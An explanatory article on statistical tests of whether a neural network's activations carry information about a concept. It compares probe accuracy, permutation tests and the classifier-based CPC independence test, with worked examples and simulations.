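# Testing whether a neural network's activations are independent of a concept: classifier-based tests, permutations and probing accuracy

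## What does it mean for activations to be independent of a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the results of earlier layers. An activation is the list that one layer computes at one position in one input. The people who build a language model don't decide that the 812th number at layer 16 will stand for past tense, so researchers have to measure what a layer carries. Usually they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a human concept from the activations, and report how often it is right. A more formal approach is to use a statistical test of whether the activations and the concept are independent, meaning that knowing one never helps to guess the other. The test produces a decision with a known rate of false alarms.

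### A layer, 2,000 prompts and a probe

Suppose a researcher has a language model whose weights are frozen and 2,000 short factual statements, half of them true and half false. The researcher runs each statement through the model and saves the activation at the last word in one middle layer, which gives 2,000 vectors of, say, 4,096 numbers each. The concept variable is each statement's label, which is "yes" if the statement is true and "no" if it is false. Because the labels are balanced, someone who ignored the activations and always answered "yes" would be right 50% of the time.

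A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "yes" when the sum is above zero. Training finds good weights. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also combine the numbers in other ways, such as by responding when two of them have the same sign. Training either kind of probe leaves the network under study unchanged. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that linear probes test whether a property is linearly accessible and nonlinear probes test whether a more expressive mapping can retrieve it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" and compared probes to thermometers that take readings at different places in the network without influencing it.

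A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is very weak evidence that activations depend on a concept, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can nearly always match every training label, even if the labels are random. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how language models respond to conflicts between values, warns of this problem for its own probe, which has 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. In the running example, the researcher might train the probe on 1,600 statements and test it on the other 400, the same split that *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses for a dataset of 2,000 sentences.

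*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that represent single words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, to see how much syntax the network had learned without any being built in. Alain and Bengio applied the method to image models that year. They described a probe as a way to find out whether there is "any information about factor ____" in some part of a model, where the researcher fills in the blank.

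Accuracy alone does not settle that question. Belinkov imagines an experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and points out that the number by itself does not show whether the score is high or low. Low scores are even harder to interpret. If the probe in the running example gets 54% of the 400 held-out statements right, the layer may carry a little information about whether statements are true, or the probe may have been lucky. Tossing a coin for each statement would do at least that well about 6% of the time. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which presents a method for removing a concept from a network's representations, adds an independence test to its probes because probes "can miss leakage or overfit noise".

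### Independence, and the two distributions it compares

Write A for the activation and C for the concept. They are independent if, for every value a that the activation can take,

P(C = yes | A = a) = P(C = yes).

In the running example, the right-hand side is one half. Someone who knew all 4,096 numbers would still have even odds of guessing correctly whether the statement was true, and no calculation on them would improve those odds.

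An equivalent definition uses pairs of an activation and a label. In the joint distribution, the activation and the label come from the same statement. In the product distribution, they come from two statements drawn separately. The activations are independent of the concept if the two distributions are equal. *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data* (Cai, Lei and Roeder, 2021) states the hypothesis of independence in this form.

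A made-up case with a single coordinate of the activation, reduced to its sign, shows what a difference between the two looks like.

| Coordinate | True pairs: yes | True pairs: no | Separate draws: yes | Separate draws: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Negative | 15% | 35% | 25% | 25% |

In both distributions, the coordinate is positive half of the time and the label is "yes" half of the time. The distributions differ only in how the coordinate and the label are related. The rule "answer yes when the coordinate is positive" is right for 70% of the true pairs and for 50% of the pairs whose coordinate and label come from separate draws.

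For a balanced yes/no concept, activations are independent of the concept exactly when no rule that reads them can predict it with accuracy above ½. Under independence, any such rule is right with probability P(rule answers yes) × ½ + P(rule answers no) × ½ = ½. If A and C are dependent, the probability of "yes" differs from ½ for some activations, and a rule that picks the more likely answer for each activation is right more than half the time. For an unbalanced concept, dependence doesn't guarantee that any rule is more accurate than always giving the more common answer. For example, if 90% of the statements were true and the probability of "yes" varied only between 85% and 95% depending on the activation, the best rule would still be to answer "yes" every time, with 90% accuracy.

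A linear probe may be unable to express the rule that beats a coin flip. Suppose two coordinates have four equally common combinations of signs, and a statement is true exactly when the signs agree. Neither coordinate alone helps predict whether the statement is true. If the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, a straight line can put at most three corners on the correct side, so the best linear probe scores 75%, while a nonlinear probe can score 100%.

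These probabilities come from drawing statements and their labels from a larger population, since the network itself is fixed. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the usual setup, in which the input is a random variable and the representation is a deterministic function of it. Running the same statement through the frozen model twice gives the same 4,096 numbers. A claim of independence is therefore about one network, one layer, one position and one population of prompts. If the researcher had made the false statements by adding "not" to true ones, the activations could depend on truth merely because they encode the word "not". That source of dependence would be gone if "not" were equally common among true and false statements.

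### Why shuffled labels can serve as a reference

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data may contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that A and C are independent. The researcher computes a number from the data, the test statistic, and compares it with the values it would take if the null hypothesis were true. Nobody can write down the distribution of a vector with 4,096 coordinates, but the researcher can get these values by shuffling the labels and recomputing the statistic.

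Four statements are enough to see why. Keep just one coordinate of each activation, and let the values be 2.1, −0.4, 1.7 and −1.3, with the labels yes, no, yes, no. If the researcher drew the statements independently and the null hypothesis holds, the probability of this dataset (strictly, its density) is a plain product:

P(2.1) × P(−0.4) × P(1.7) × P(−1.3) × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½.

If the activations are independent of the concept, reordering the labels leaves every factor of the joint probability unchanged. Two yeses and two noes can be assigned to four statements in six ways, so each assignment has a probability of one in six, whatever the distribution of the activations. The test statistic can be the mean of the coordinate among the yeses minus its mean among the noes.

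| Labels | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| yes, no, yes, no (the real order) | 2.75 |
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.65 |
| no, yes, yes, no | 0.25 |
| yes, no, no, yes | −0.25 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.65 |
| no, yes, no, yes | −2.75 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Of the six arrangements, only the real one reaches 2.75, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

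If the activations depend on the concept, the possible arrangements of labels are no longer equally likely. Suppose that a statement is true with a probability of 90% when its coordinate is positive and 10% when it is negative. Given the four activations, the real order of labels then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, while the complete reversal has a probability of 0.0001. The real order accounts for about 95% of the total probability of the six arrangements, so shuffling the labels no longer produces datasets with the same distribution as real ones.

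This argument relies on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same after every reordering. Exchangeable labels need not be independent. In the running example, exactly 1,000 of the 2,000 labels are "yes", so if the first label is "yes", the chance that the second is also "yes" falls slightly, from 1,000 in 2,000 to 999 in 1,999. Every order of the labels is still equally likely. Under the null hypothesis, this remains true when the activations are held fixed, which is why the researcher can shuffle the labels.

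Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under exchangeability, the p-value falls at or below any threshold t with a probability of at most t. The result holds for any test statistic that the researcher fixes before seeing the data, and for samples of any size. Since 2,000 labels have far too many orders to list, the researcher draws M random shuffles, counts the k of them whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and computes

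p = (1 + k) / (1 + M).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real order. Without them, the p-value could be zero. With 999 shuffles, none of which gives a statistic as extreme as the real one, p is 0.001. Cai and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need repeated shuffles. It trains a classifier to tell true pairs from cyclically shifted ones.

The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a level chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05. This level is the maximum rate of false rejections. If truth and activations were independent and the researcher repeated the whole study many times with new statements, a test at the 0.05 level would reject independence in at most 5% of the repetitions. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that independence has a 3% chance of being true, and it does not measure how strong the dependence is.

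Power is the probability that the test rejects independence when the dependence is real. A test can have a good level and no power. With two true statements and two false ones, the p-value can never fall below 1/6, so a test at the 0.05 level will never reject, however strongly truth and activations are related. Using more statements increases power, and so does choosing a suitable statistic. For example, the difference in means can't detect the dependence if a statement is true when two coordinates have the same sign, because each coordinate then has the same average among the true statements as among the false ones.

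A known error rate is especially useful to interpretability researchers because they run many tests. Someone who tests 32 layers for 50 concepts runs 1,600 tests, and if none of the concepts were there, a level of 0.05 would allow 80 false discoveries on average. Knowing the level lets the researcher predict this number and correct for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a well-known case in which a standard analysis of brain scans, without such a correction, found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead fish. The paper argues that findings about neural networks should be tested against explicit alternative hypotheses, with the uncertainty stated.

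### Four meanings of "the model represents the concept"

A small p-value in the running example would tempt many people to write that the model represents truth. That sentence can make at least four claims:

1. The activations and the concept are dependent, so that some function of the activation helps to predict whether a statement is true.
2. A linear probe can read the concept, so that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is enough.
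3. Training put the information there, and the same network with random weights would not carry it to the same degree.
4. The network uses the information, so that its later computations would come out differently if the information changed.

Researchers in several fields distinguish between carrying information and using it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of "representation" in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels: states that carry information, states that hold it in a useful or usable form, and states that the system actually uses. They give the retina as an example of the difference between the first two levels. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them much further before a simple decoder could read it. Usable information can also go unused. Barez and colleagues note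 that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria, due to Harding, that also list information and use as separate requirements.

The claim about training is separate from the three levels. Testing it requires a comparison with random-weight networks, which Méloux and colleagues propose as a standard check.

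A layer depends on truth if a linear probe can read truth from it, or if the network uses information about truth that the layer carries. Dependence implies neither of these, and the pattern of agreeing signs is an example of dependence that a linear probe cannot read. An independence test is evidence only about dependence. Baker and colleagues also require that the dependence not be spurious, but a p-value guards only against dependence that appears by chance in the sample. If the false statements are the ones with "not" in them, a layer that only registers that word will depend on truth in that population, and rejecting independence will be correct.

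## How does the classifier-based independence test work?

The choice of test statistic can greatly affect the power of an independence test. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024) gives an extreme example in which two normal variables, X and Y, are drawn independently, and then the fifteenth decimal place of Y is replaced with that of X. A statistic based on distances between points would need impractically many samples to detect the link, while a function that extracts only the fifteenth digit would make it obvious.

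Nobody knows in advance which function of the 4,096 coordinates corresponds to that digit, so Cai and colleagues use a classifier to find it. In their Circularly Permuted Classification (CPC) test, the classifier learns to distinguish true activation-concept pairs from mismatched ones on half of the data. The researcher then checks whether the difference the classifier learned also appears in the other half.

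### The steps

For the 2,000 true and false statements, the procedure is as follows.

1. Split the statements into two halves of 1,000. A larger training part would give a better classifier but leave fewer pairs for the test, and Cai and colleagues found that equal halves worked very well in their simulations.
2. In each half, pair activation 1 with the concept value of statement 2, activation 2 with that of statement 3, and so on, and pair the last activation with the first concept value. Each half now has 1,000 true pairs and 1,000 shifted pairs.
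3. Train a classifier on the first half to tell true pairs from shifted ones. Its input is an activation together with a concept value, and its output is a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pair is a true one.
4. Freeze the classifier and use it to score the 2,000 pairs in the second half.
5. Compare every true pair in the second half with every shifted pair, and compute R, the share of these comparisons in which the true pair has the lower score.
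6. Subtract ½ from R and divide by the estimated standard deviation of R. Call the result z.
7. Read the p-value from the standard normal curve, as the probability of a value at or below z.

Write θ̂(a, c) for the score of activation a with concept value c, and n for the number of statements in the second half. Then

R = (1/n²) × the number of combinations (i, j) for which θ̂(Aᵢ, Cᵢ) < θ̂(Aⱼ, Cⱼ₊₁).

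The table illustrates the counting with four test statements. It shows only one coordinate of each activation and uses made-up scores from a classifier that has learned to associate positive values with "yes".

| Coordinate | Own label | Score of true pair | Next statement's label | Score of shifted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | yes | 0.64 | no | 0.18 |
| −0.4 | no | 0.53 | no | 0.53 |
| −1.3 | no | 0.58 | yes | 0.38 |
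| 1.7 | yes | 0.62 | yes | 0.62 |

In two of the 16 comparisons, the true pair has a lower score than a shifted pair (0.53 and 0.58 against 0.62). Two more are ties, because two statements have the same label as their successor, which makes their shifted pairs identical to their true pairs. If each tie counts as half, R is 3/16, or about 0.19.

Machine-learning researchers usually report 1 − R, which is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a random true pair gets a higher score than a random shifted pair. If the activations and the concept are independent, both R and the AUC should be close to ½. If the classifier has found a real difference between true and shifted pairs, R falls below ½, so only small values of R count against independence.

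The estimated standard deviation of R is σ̂/√n, where

σ̂² = 1/6 − (2/n) Σ ĥ(Aᵢ, Cᵢ) ĥ(Aᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁) − (2/n) Σ ĥ(Aᵢ₊₁, Cᵢ₊₁) ĥ(Aᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁),

and ĥ(a, c) is ½ minus the share of shifted test pairs that score no higher than θ̂(a, c). The two sums correct for overlap between the true and the shifted pairs. The first runs over pairs with the same activation, and the second over pairs with the same concept value.

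Suppose both sums are near zero, so σ̂² is 1/6. With 1,000 test statements, the standard deviation of R is √(1/6,000), or 0.0129. If R is 0.46, z is −0.04/0.0129, or −3.1, and the p-value is about 0.001.

### What the score estimates

A perfect classifier would not reach 100% accuracy at this task, because many shifted pairs look just like true ones. The best it can do is report the right odds. True and shifted pairs are equally common, so by Bayes' rule the odds that a pair (a, c) is a true one are

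θ(a, c) / (1 − θ(a, c)) = L(a, c) = joint density at (a, c) / product density at (a, c).

L is the likelihood ratio of the joint to the product distribution. Under independence, L is 1 everywhere and the ideal score is ½ for every pair. In the previous section's made-up table, a positive coordinate with the label "yes" accounted for 35% of the true pairs and 25% of the separate draws, so L is 1.4 and the ideal score is 0.58. For a positive coordinate with the label "no", L is 0.6 and the ideal score is 0.375.

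The score thus compresses 4,096 coordinates and a label into one number, and for the purpose of telling the two distributions apart, an ideal score loses nothing. Limnios and Clémençon (2024), in *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence*, whose test also ranks true pairs against shuffled ones, prove that the highest AUC any score can reach is exactly ½ if the variables are independent and above ½ if they are not. Cai and colleagues derive the size of the gap. For the ideal score, the expected value of R is

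½ − ¼ × the average of |L − L′|,

where L and L′ are the likelihood ratios of two pairs drawn separately from the product distribution. In the made-up table, L and L′ are each 1.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so they differ by 0.8 half of the time. The average difference is 0.4 and the expected R is 0.40. With 1,000 test statements and a variance of 1/6, that gives a z of about −7.7.

The same formula gives the lowest expected R for a balanced yes/no concept. If the activation revealed perfectly whether each statement was true, L would be 2 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, and the expected R would be 0.25. It can't go lower, because half of the shifted pairs have the right label by chance. An R of 0.25 is therefore the strongest result to expect from the running example, even though the equivalent AUC of 0.75 looks middling. The expected R can be lower for a concept with many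 possible values, because a shifted value is then seldom the right one.

### Why one shift is enough

Most tests of this kind need hundreds of shuffles because the distribution of their statistic under independence depends on the unknown distribution of the data. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) shows that, for one statistic that compares two samples, the shape of this distribution depends heavily on the number of categories in the data. Cai and colleagues avoid the shuffles by using ranks.

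We can replace each score with its rank, a fraction between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest) relative to the scores of pairs from the product distribution. If activations and concept are independent, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier or the shape of the data, so each has a variance of 1/12. Apart from a negligible remainder, R − ½ is the average rank of the shifted pairs minus the average rank of the true pairs. If all 2n ranks were independent, the variance of √n × R would be 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, which is the leading term of σ̂².

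The pairs aren't all independent, because each activation and each concept value appears once in a true pair and once in a shifted pair. But each true pair overlaps with only two of the 1,000 shifted pairs. With so few overlaps, averages still follow a normal curve closely when the sample is large, and the two sums in σ̂² adjust the curve's width. Cai and colleagues also describe versions that compare average scores or average log-odds instead of ranks, but these would need extra assumptions about how the scores are distributed and would be more sensitive to outliers.

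The overlap has an advantage, which the proof makes visible. Any rank can be written as

½ + (a part that depends only on the activation) + (a part that depends only on the concept value) + (an interaction part).

A classifier may, for instance, give high scores to long statements whatever their label. This effect belongs to the activation's part, and it would add noise if the true and shifted pairs came from different statements. Both sets contain the same 1,000 activations, so subtracting one average from the other cancels the activation parts exactly. The concept parts cancel in the same way, which leaves only the interaction part. Under independence, σ² is twice the variance of the interaction part. If the activation and concept parts accounted for half the variance of the ranks, σ² would be 1/12 instead of 1/6, and an R of 0.46 would give a z of −4.4.

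Limnios and Clémençon instead use each test example only once. They keep some examples as true pairs and shuffle the concept values of the others to make mismatched pairs. Under independence, all the pairs are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the null distribution of the rank statistic is known exactly for every sample size. However, this leaves fewer pairs, which makes the test less sensitive. If 1,000 test statements yield 500 true and 500 mismatched pairs, the standard deviation of R is 0.0183 instead of 0.0129, and an R of 0.46 gives a p-value of 0.014 instead of 0.001.

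Xu and colleagues train a neural network on one part of the data to give true pairs high scores. They then shuffle the pairs in the other part many times and check whether the true pairing has an unusually high average score. The shuffling takes little computation because the network stays fixed. For a yes/no concept and 1,000 test statements, there are only 2,000 possible scores, one for each activation with each label, and each shuffle only requires looking up 1,000 of them. Using the normal curve instead of shuffling therefore saves very little time once the classifier is trained, though it would save a lot if every shuffle required retraining the classifier.

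### When the p-value is valid, and when the test has power

Cai and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 covers the case in which activations and concept are independent. As the two halves of the data grow, the distribution of z approaches the standard normal curve under these conditions:

- The test examples are independent draws from one population. A set of statements with several versions of each fact would break this condition.
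- The scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero.
- The rank of a score is not simply a function of the activation plus a function of the concept value. If it were, everything would cancel and σ would be zero.
- The variance σ² does not shrink too fast as the number of test examples grows.

When the concept is a yes/no label, about half of the shifted pairs are identical to true pairs, as in the table of four statements. Identical pairs get the same score, but this causes only about 500 ties in the million comparisons between 1,000 true and 1,000 shifted pairs. A classifier that gives the same score to many different activations is a bigger problem. Cai and colleagues attach a random number to every pair and use it to break ties.

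The theorem describes large samples and does not give an exact guarantee for 1,000 statements. It bounds the largest gap between the normal curve and the distribution of the leading part of R, but the bound contains a constant known only to be below 8. With 1,000 test pairs, a variance of 1/6 and a constant of 8, the bound is above 3, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For samples of this size, the evidence that the test keeps its level comes from simulations.

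None of the conditions requires the classifier to be accurate. The classifier was trained on only the first half of the data, so it is a fixed function when applied to the second half. Under independence, an activation paired with its own label has the same distribution as an activation paired with the next statement's label, so any fixed function of these pairs also has the same distribution. If the network stopped training too early or memorized its training pairs, its scores will be uninformative, R will be near ½, and the test will reject about as often as its level allows. The researcher can try as many architectures and settings as they like on the first half, but choosing among them by their p-values on the second half would break the guarantee.

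If activations and concept are dependent, the quality of the classifier decides whether the test notices. Theorem 3.2 gives a sufficient condition. Let μ be the probability that a true pair scores lower than a shifted pair under the ideal score. Suppose that, after some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, the estimated likelihood ratio differs from the real one by less than ¼ − μ/2 on average, with a fixed margin to spare. Then z goes to minus infinity as the sample grows, and the test is certain to reject eventually. (The printed theorem has plus infinity, but the proof arrives at minus infinity, which is the direction in which the test rejects.)

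Cai and colleagues describe this condition as much weaker than consistency, since the error doesn't have to vanish as the data grow. It can still be demanding. In the made-up table, μ is 0.40, so the average error must stay below 0.05, whereas a classifier that had learned nothing and always answered ½ would have an average error of 0.4. However, the proof shows that a weaker condition is enough. True pairs only have to outscore shifted pairs with a probability that exceeds ½ by some fixed margin, so the test can work with a classifier that has learned only part of the dependence.

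The classifier learns from true and shifted pairs that overlap, while textbook theory assumes two independent samples. Cai and colleagues prove that any harm from the overlap disappears as the sample grows for models with a fixed number of parameters and for sparse regressions, in which only a few of a very large number of terms matter. They don't prove this for neural networks, which they use in practice. If the overlap did harm a neural network's training, the test would lose power, but its false-rejection rate would not change.

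### Why logistic regression finds nothing

The simplest classifier to try would be a logistic regression on the concatenated pair, which consists of the 4,096 activation coordinates and the label. It computes a weighted sum of these 4,097 numbers and turns it into a probability. Logistic regression is also the most common linear probe, but it has no power in the CPC test, even when a linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from the activations.

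The shift changes only which label is paired with which activation. The true pairs and the shifted pairs in the training half contain the same 1,000 activations and the same 1,000 labels, so every coordinate has the same average in both sets. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the training loss along each weight is proportional to the difference between these averages, so every slope is zero. The loss of a logistic regression is convex (bowl-shaped), so this point is a minimum. The best fit therefore gives every pair a score of ½. All the test pairs tie, random numbers break the ties, and a test at the 0.05 level rejects independence 5% of the time whether or not there is dependence.

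This is the same problem as the square's four corners, with the label in place of the second coordinate. If positive values go with "yes", true pairs fall at two opposite corners, while shifted pairs fall at all four equally often.

Lang, Liu and Qin (2026), in *Deep conditional distribution estimation via nonparametric exponential tilt models*, make the point in general form. They write the logarithm of the joint density as

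log f(a, c) = (a term in a) + (a term in c) + φ(a, c) + a constant,

and show that the two variables are independent if and only if φ is itself a sum of a function of a and a function of c. The log-odds of the ideal CPC score are φ plus terms in a alone and c alone. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a plain sum, so the only joint distribution it can describe correctly is an independent one. Lang and colleagues build their own test on this fact. They fit φ with a neural network, compare the fit with φ = 0, and get the p-value by shuffling.

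Cai and colleagues warn that linear methods "cannot perform very well" here, and they use neural networks. A researcher who wants to keep a logistic regression can supply the interaction between the label and the activations by hand. This means coding "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, multiplying every activation coordinate by the label's code, and training on the 4,096 products. The classifier then gives a high score when a weighted sum of the coordinates has the same sign as the label, so it is effectively a linear probe.

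### How well it does in simulations

Cai and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew whether X and Y were dependent. Each data set had 1,000 observations of two vectors, X and Y, with 100 coordinates each. Only the first coordinate of Y depended on X, and only on the first coordinate of X, so the other 198 coordinates were noise. The dependence took six forms: a straight line, a sine, an exponential, a shift in the average of Y when X changes sign, the logarithm of X squared, and the square root of the absolute value of X. The last two don't depend on the sign of X, so plain correlation misses them. They varied the signal strength from 0 to 1 and ran 1,000 repetitions per setting.

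The classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. The CPC test was compared with three established tests, which use distance correlation, ranks of distances and mutual information respectively. All three use the whole sample, while the CPC test uses half of it for training.

With no signal, the CPC test made false rejections at the intended rate. Its power rose as the signal got stronger and was high once the signal passed a threshold. It outperformed the other tests most for the logarithm, where they had very low power even with a strong signal. Distance correlation did reasonably well elsewhere, especially for strong linear dependence. The tests based on ranks of distances and on mutual information had very low power in almost every setting.

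A separate experiment kept the linear dependence at full strength and added noise coordinates. The CPC test still detected the dependence with 500 coordinates on each side. Distance correlation had high power below 200 coordinates, but its power then fell sharply. Cai and colleagues attribute the CPC test's performance to the penalty on the weights, which removes most of the noise.

That penalty suits data in which one coordinate in a hundred matters, and all of these simulations used such data. They do not show how well the test would work if many coordinates each carried a little information about a concept. In every simulation, Y was also a vector of 100 continuous numbers, not a single yes/no label. None of the competing methods was a probe, meaning a model trained to predict Y from X.

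The CPC test is faster than other independence tests in some settings and slower in others. With 1,000 observations and 500 coordinates on each side, the CPC test took about 9 seconds, while distance correlation with 200 shuffles took about 1 second. With 5,000 observations and 100 coordinates, the CPC test took 5 seconds, distance correlation took 12 seconds, and the mutual-information test took almost 10 minutes. The test based on ranks of distances ran out of memory above 2,000 observations. The CPC test's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, while the other tests' computing time grows at least with the square of the sample size.

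### 11,188 blood cells

Real data from single-cell biology motivated the method. Laboratories can now measure both which genes a cell is expressing and which stretches of its DNA are open, meaning that the cell's machinery can read them. Biologists widely assume that the two are dependent, since a gene has to be accessible before the cell can express it. Cai and colleagues used a public data set of human blood cells, of which 11,188 passed quality control. Each cell had 29,717 numbers for gene expression and 143,887 for open DNA, and about 94% of these numbers were zero.

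The three rival tests failed because they needed more than 16 gigabytes of memory. The CPC test, using a network with 2,000 units in its hidden layer, took about 14 minutes on ordinary processors. It returned a z of −80.95 and a p-value of practically zero. If half of the cells were used for testing and the variance was close to 1/6, that z corresponds to an R of about 0.06, so true pairs outscored shifted pairs in about 94% of comparisons.

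The result shows that the test can handle vectors much longer than a typical activation, though these vectors were gene counts, not network activations. The dependence in these cells was also expected and very strong, so the result is little evidence of how well the test detects weak dependence.

### Uses on activations and later work

Nobody appears to have published a CPC test of a neural network's activations. The most similar work is *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which presents a method for finding the units of a fixed, trained network that carry information about the response it predicts. The method groups units into nested clusters and tests the largest first. It tests the smaller clusters inside a cluster only if it rejects the null hypothesis for that cluster, which limits the probability of making even one false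 rejection. Each test is a test of conditional independence, and the paper applies the method to a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences in different types of cell.

Work on language models mostly uses probes and shuffled labels. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), for example, examines a language model before and after reinforcement learning on a board game. It compares each held-out AUC of a linear probe at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 999 AUCs from shuffled labels. Every real AUC was higher than all 999, so every p-value was 0.001.

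Cai and colleagues (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2024) suggest several extensions. One is to train a classifier on pairs of samples constructed to have the same distribution under other hypotheses, such as conditional independence. Another concerns the half of the data used for training. A researcher could swap the two halves and rerun the test, or repeat it with many different splits, but the resulting p-values would be dependent. Methods for combining dependent p-values exist, but Cai and colleagues leave open how to do so efficiently here.

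HKU Business School's page *Zhanrui CAI* lists no direct extension of the CPC test among Cai's selected publications, though it includes a newer independence test based on mutual information. The closest to an extension is *Model-free Change-point Detection using AUC of a Classifier* (2024), which presents a method for finding when the distribution of a data stream changes. Kanrar, Jiang and Cai train a classifier to tell the beginning of the stream from its end, then use it to score the observations in the middle. For each candidate moment in the middle, they compute the AUC between the scores before and after it. They estimate that the change happened at the moment with the highest AUC, provided that this AUC is too high to be due to chance.

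## Is it better than testing an ordinary probe's held-out accuracy?

For a yes/no concept, the CPC test is usually no better than a direct probe test, which trains a probe to predict the concept and checks whether its held-out accuracy is too high to be due to chance. The direct test is as valid as the CPC test and often needs fewer test examples. The CPC test can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but only because it contains a neural network. A researcher can use the same network as a probe. The CPC test is more useful for concepts that are hard to predict directly, such as long vectors or passages of text.

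### What a linear probe misses

Suppose two coordinates of the activation are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is "yes" when their product is +1. The four possible pairs are the corners of the square from the first section, where the best straight line classifies 75% of cases correctly and a nonlinear probe can classify them all correctly.

A trained linear probe typically does worse than that, because training minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. Each coordinate has the same average among the yeses as among the noes, so with unlimited data logistic regression sets every weight to zero, as it does in the CPC test, and scores 50%. With limited data the weights are small random numbers, and the resulting line gets one, two or three corners right, with an average of about two.

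Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, simulated a less extreme case with 100 treated and 100 untreated units and three measurements per unit. Each measurement on its own had the same distribution in both groups, but the measurements were correlated only in the treated group. Logistic regression on the three measurements could not tell the groups apart. Logistic regression that also used the products of pairs of measurements could, and so could a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

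The pattern also appeared in real data. An earlier study of Chechnya had matched bombed villages with similar villages that were not bombed, and the two groups looked almost completely balanced on each characteristic taken separately. The classifiers could still tell the groups apart by combinations of characteristics.

### Any probe can have a valid p-value

A flexible classifier and a valid p-value are separate things, and a researcher can have either without the other. Suppose the researcher trains a probe of any kind on one set of statements, freezes it and applies it to n new ones. If a balanced concept is independent of the activations, each new label is a coin flip, whatever the probe predicts. Each prediction is then right with probability ½, and the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution for n coin flips. For large n,

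z = 2(accuracy − ½)√n.

The binomial test requires much the same conditions as the CPC test, but its p-value is exact for any n, whereas the CPC test's p-value relies on a large-sample normal approximation.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, derive the approximate power of this test at level α:

Φ( (ε√n − z_α/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, ε is the amount by which the probe's true accuracy exceeds ½, and z_α is 1.645 for a level of 0.05. A probe that is right 55% of the time has a 64% chance of producing a rejection with 400 test statements and a 94% chance with 1,000. The formula also shows a trade-off. A more flexible probe may have a larger ε, but it needs more training data, which leaves a smaller n.

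Shuffling the test labels while keeping the predictions fixed gives nearly the same answer. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) uses this method on a classifier that reads digits from recordings of brain activity. The classifier got 22.6% of 1,000 test examples right. None of 100,000 shuffles of the labels reached that accuracy, so the p-value was 1/100,001.

Using a flexible model with a textbook formula and no held-out data can produce many false rejections. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov took records of 1,003 drug defendants assigned to nine groups of judges and shuffled the assignments. They then used the standard likelihood-ratio test for logistic regression to test whether the defendants' characteristics predicted their group. With 22 coefficients, the test made false rejections 5% to 7% of the time. With 206 coefficients, which included terms for pairs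 of characteristics, the rate was about 35%. Their own test avoids this problem by retraining the classifier after every shuffle. It can use accuracy on the training data because the classifier overfits the shuffled labels as much as the real ones.

### When one answer is more common

If 70% of the statements are true, a probe that always outputs "yes" is right 70% of the time, so a test that compares its accuracy with 50% would falsely reject independence almost every time. Comparing it with 70% is safe, since no probe can do better than that under independence, but the test can then miss real dependence.

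Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, instead average the probe's error rates on the two classes. Under independence the probe answers "yes" equally often for true and false statements, so its accuracies on the two classes add up to 1 and average ½, however unbalanced the classes are. Write r₁ and r₀ for the accuracies on the n₁ true and n₀ false test statements. The test statistic is

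z = (r₁ + r₀ − 1) / √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ ).

Suppose a probe is tested on 280 true and 120 false statements, and gets 224 of the true ones (80%) and 36 of the false ones (30%) right. Its overall accuracy is 65%, worse than the 70% it would get by always answering "yes". But the average of 80% and 30% is 55%, which gives a z of 2.08 and a p-value of 0.02. So the activations do carry information about truth, even though the probe's overall accuracy is below the baseline.

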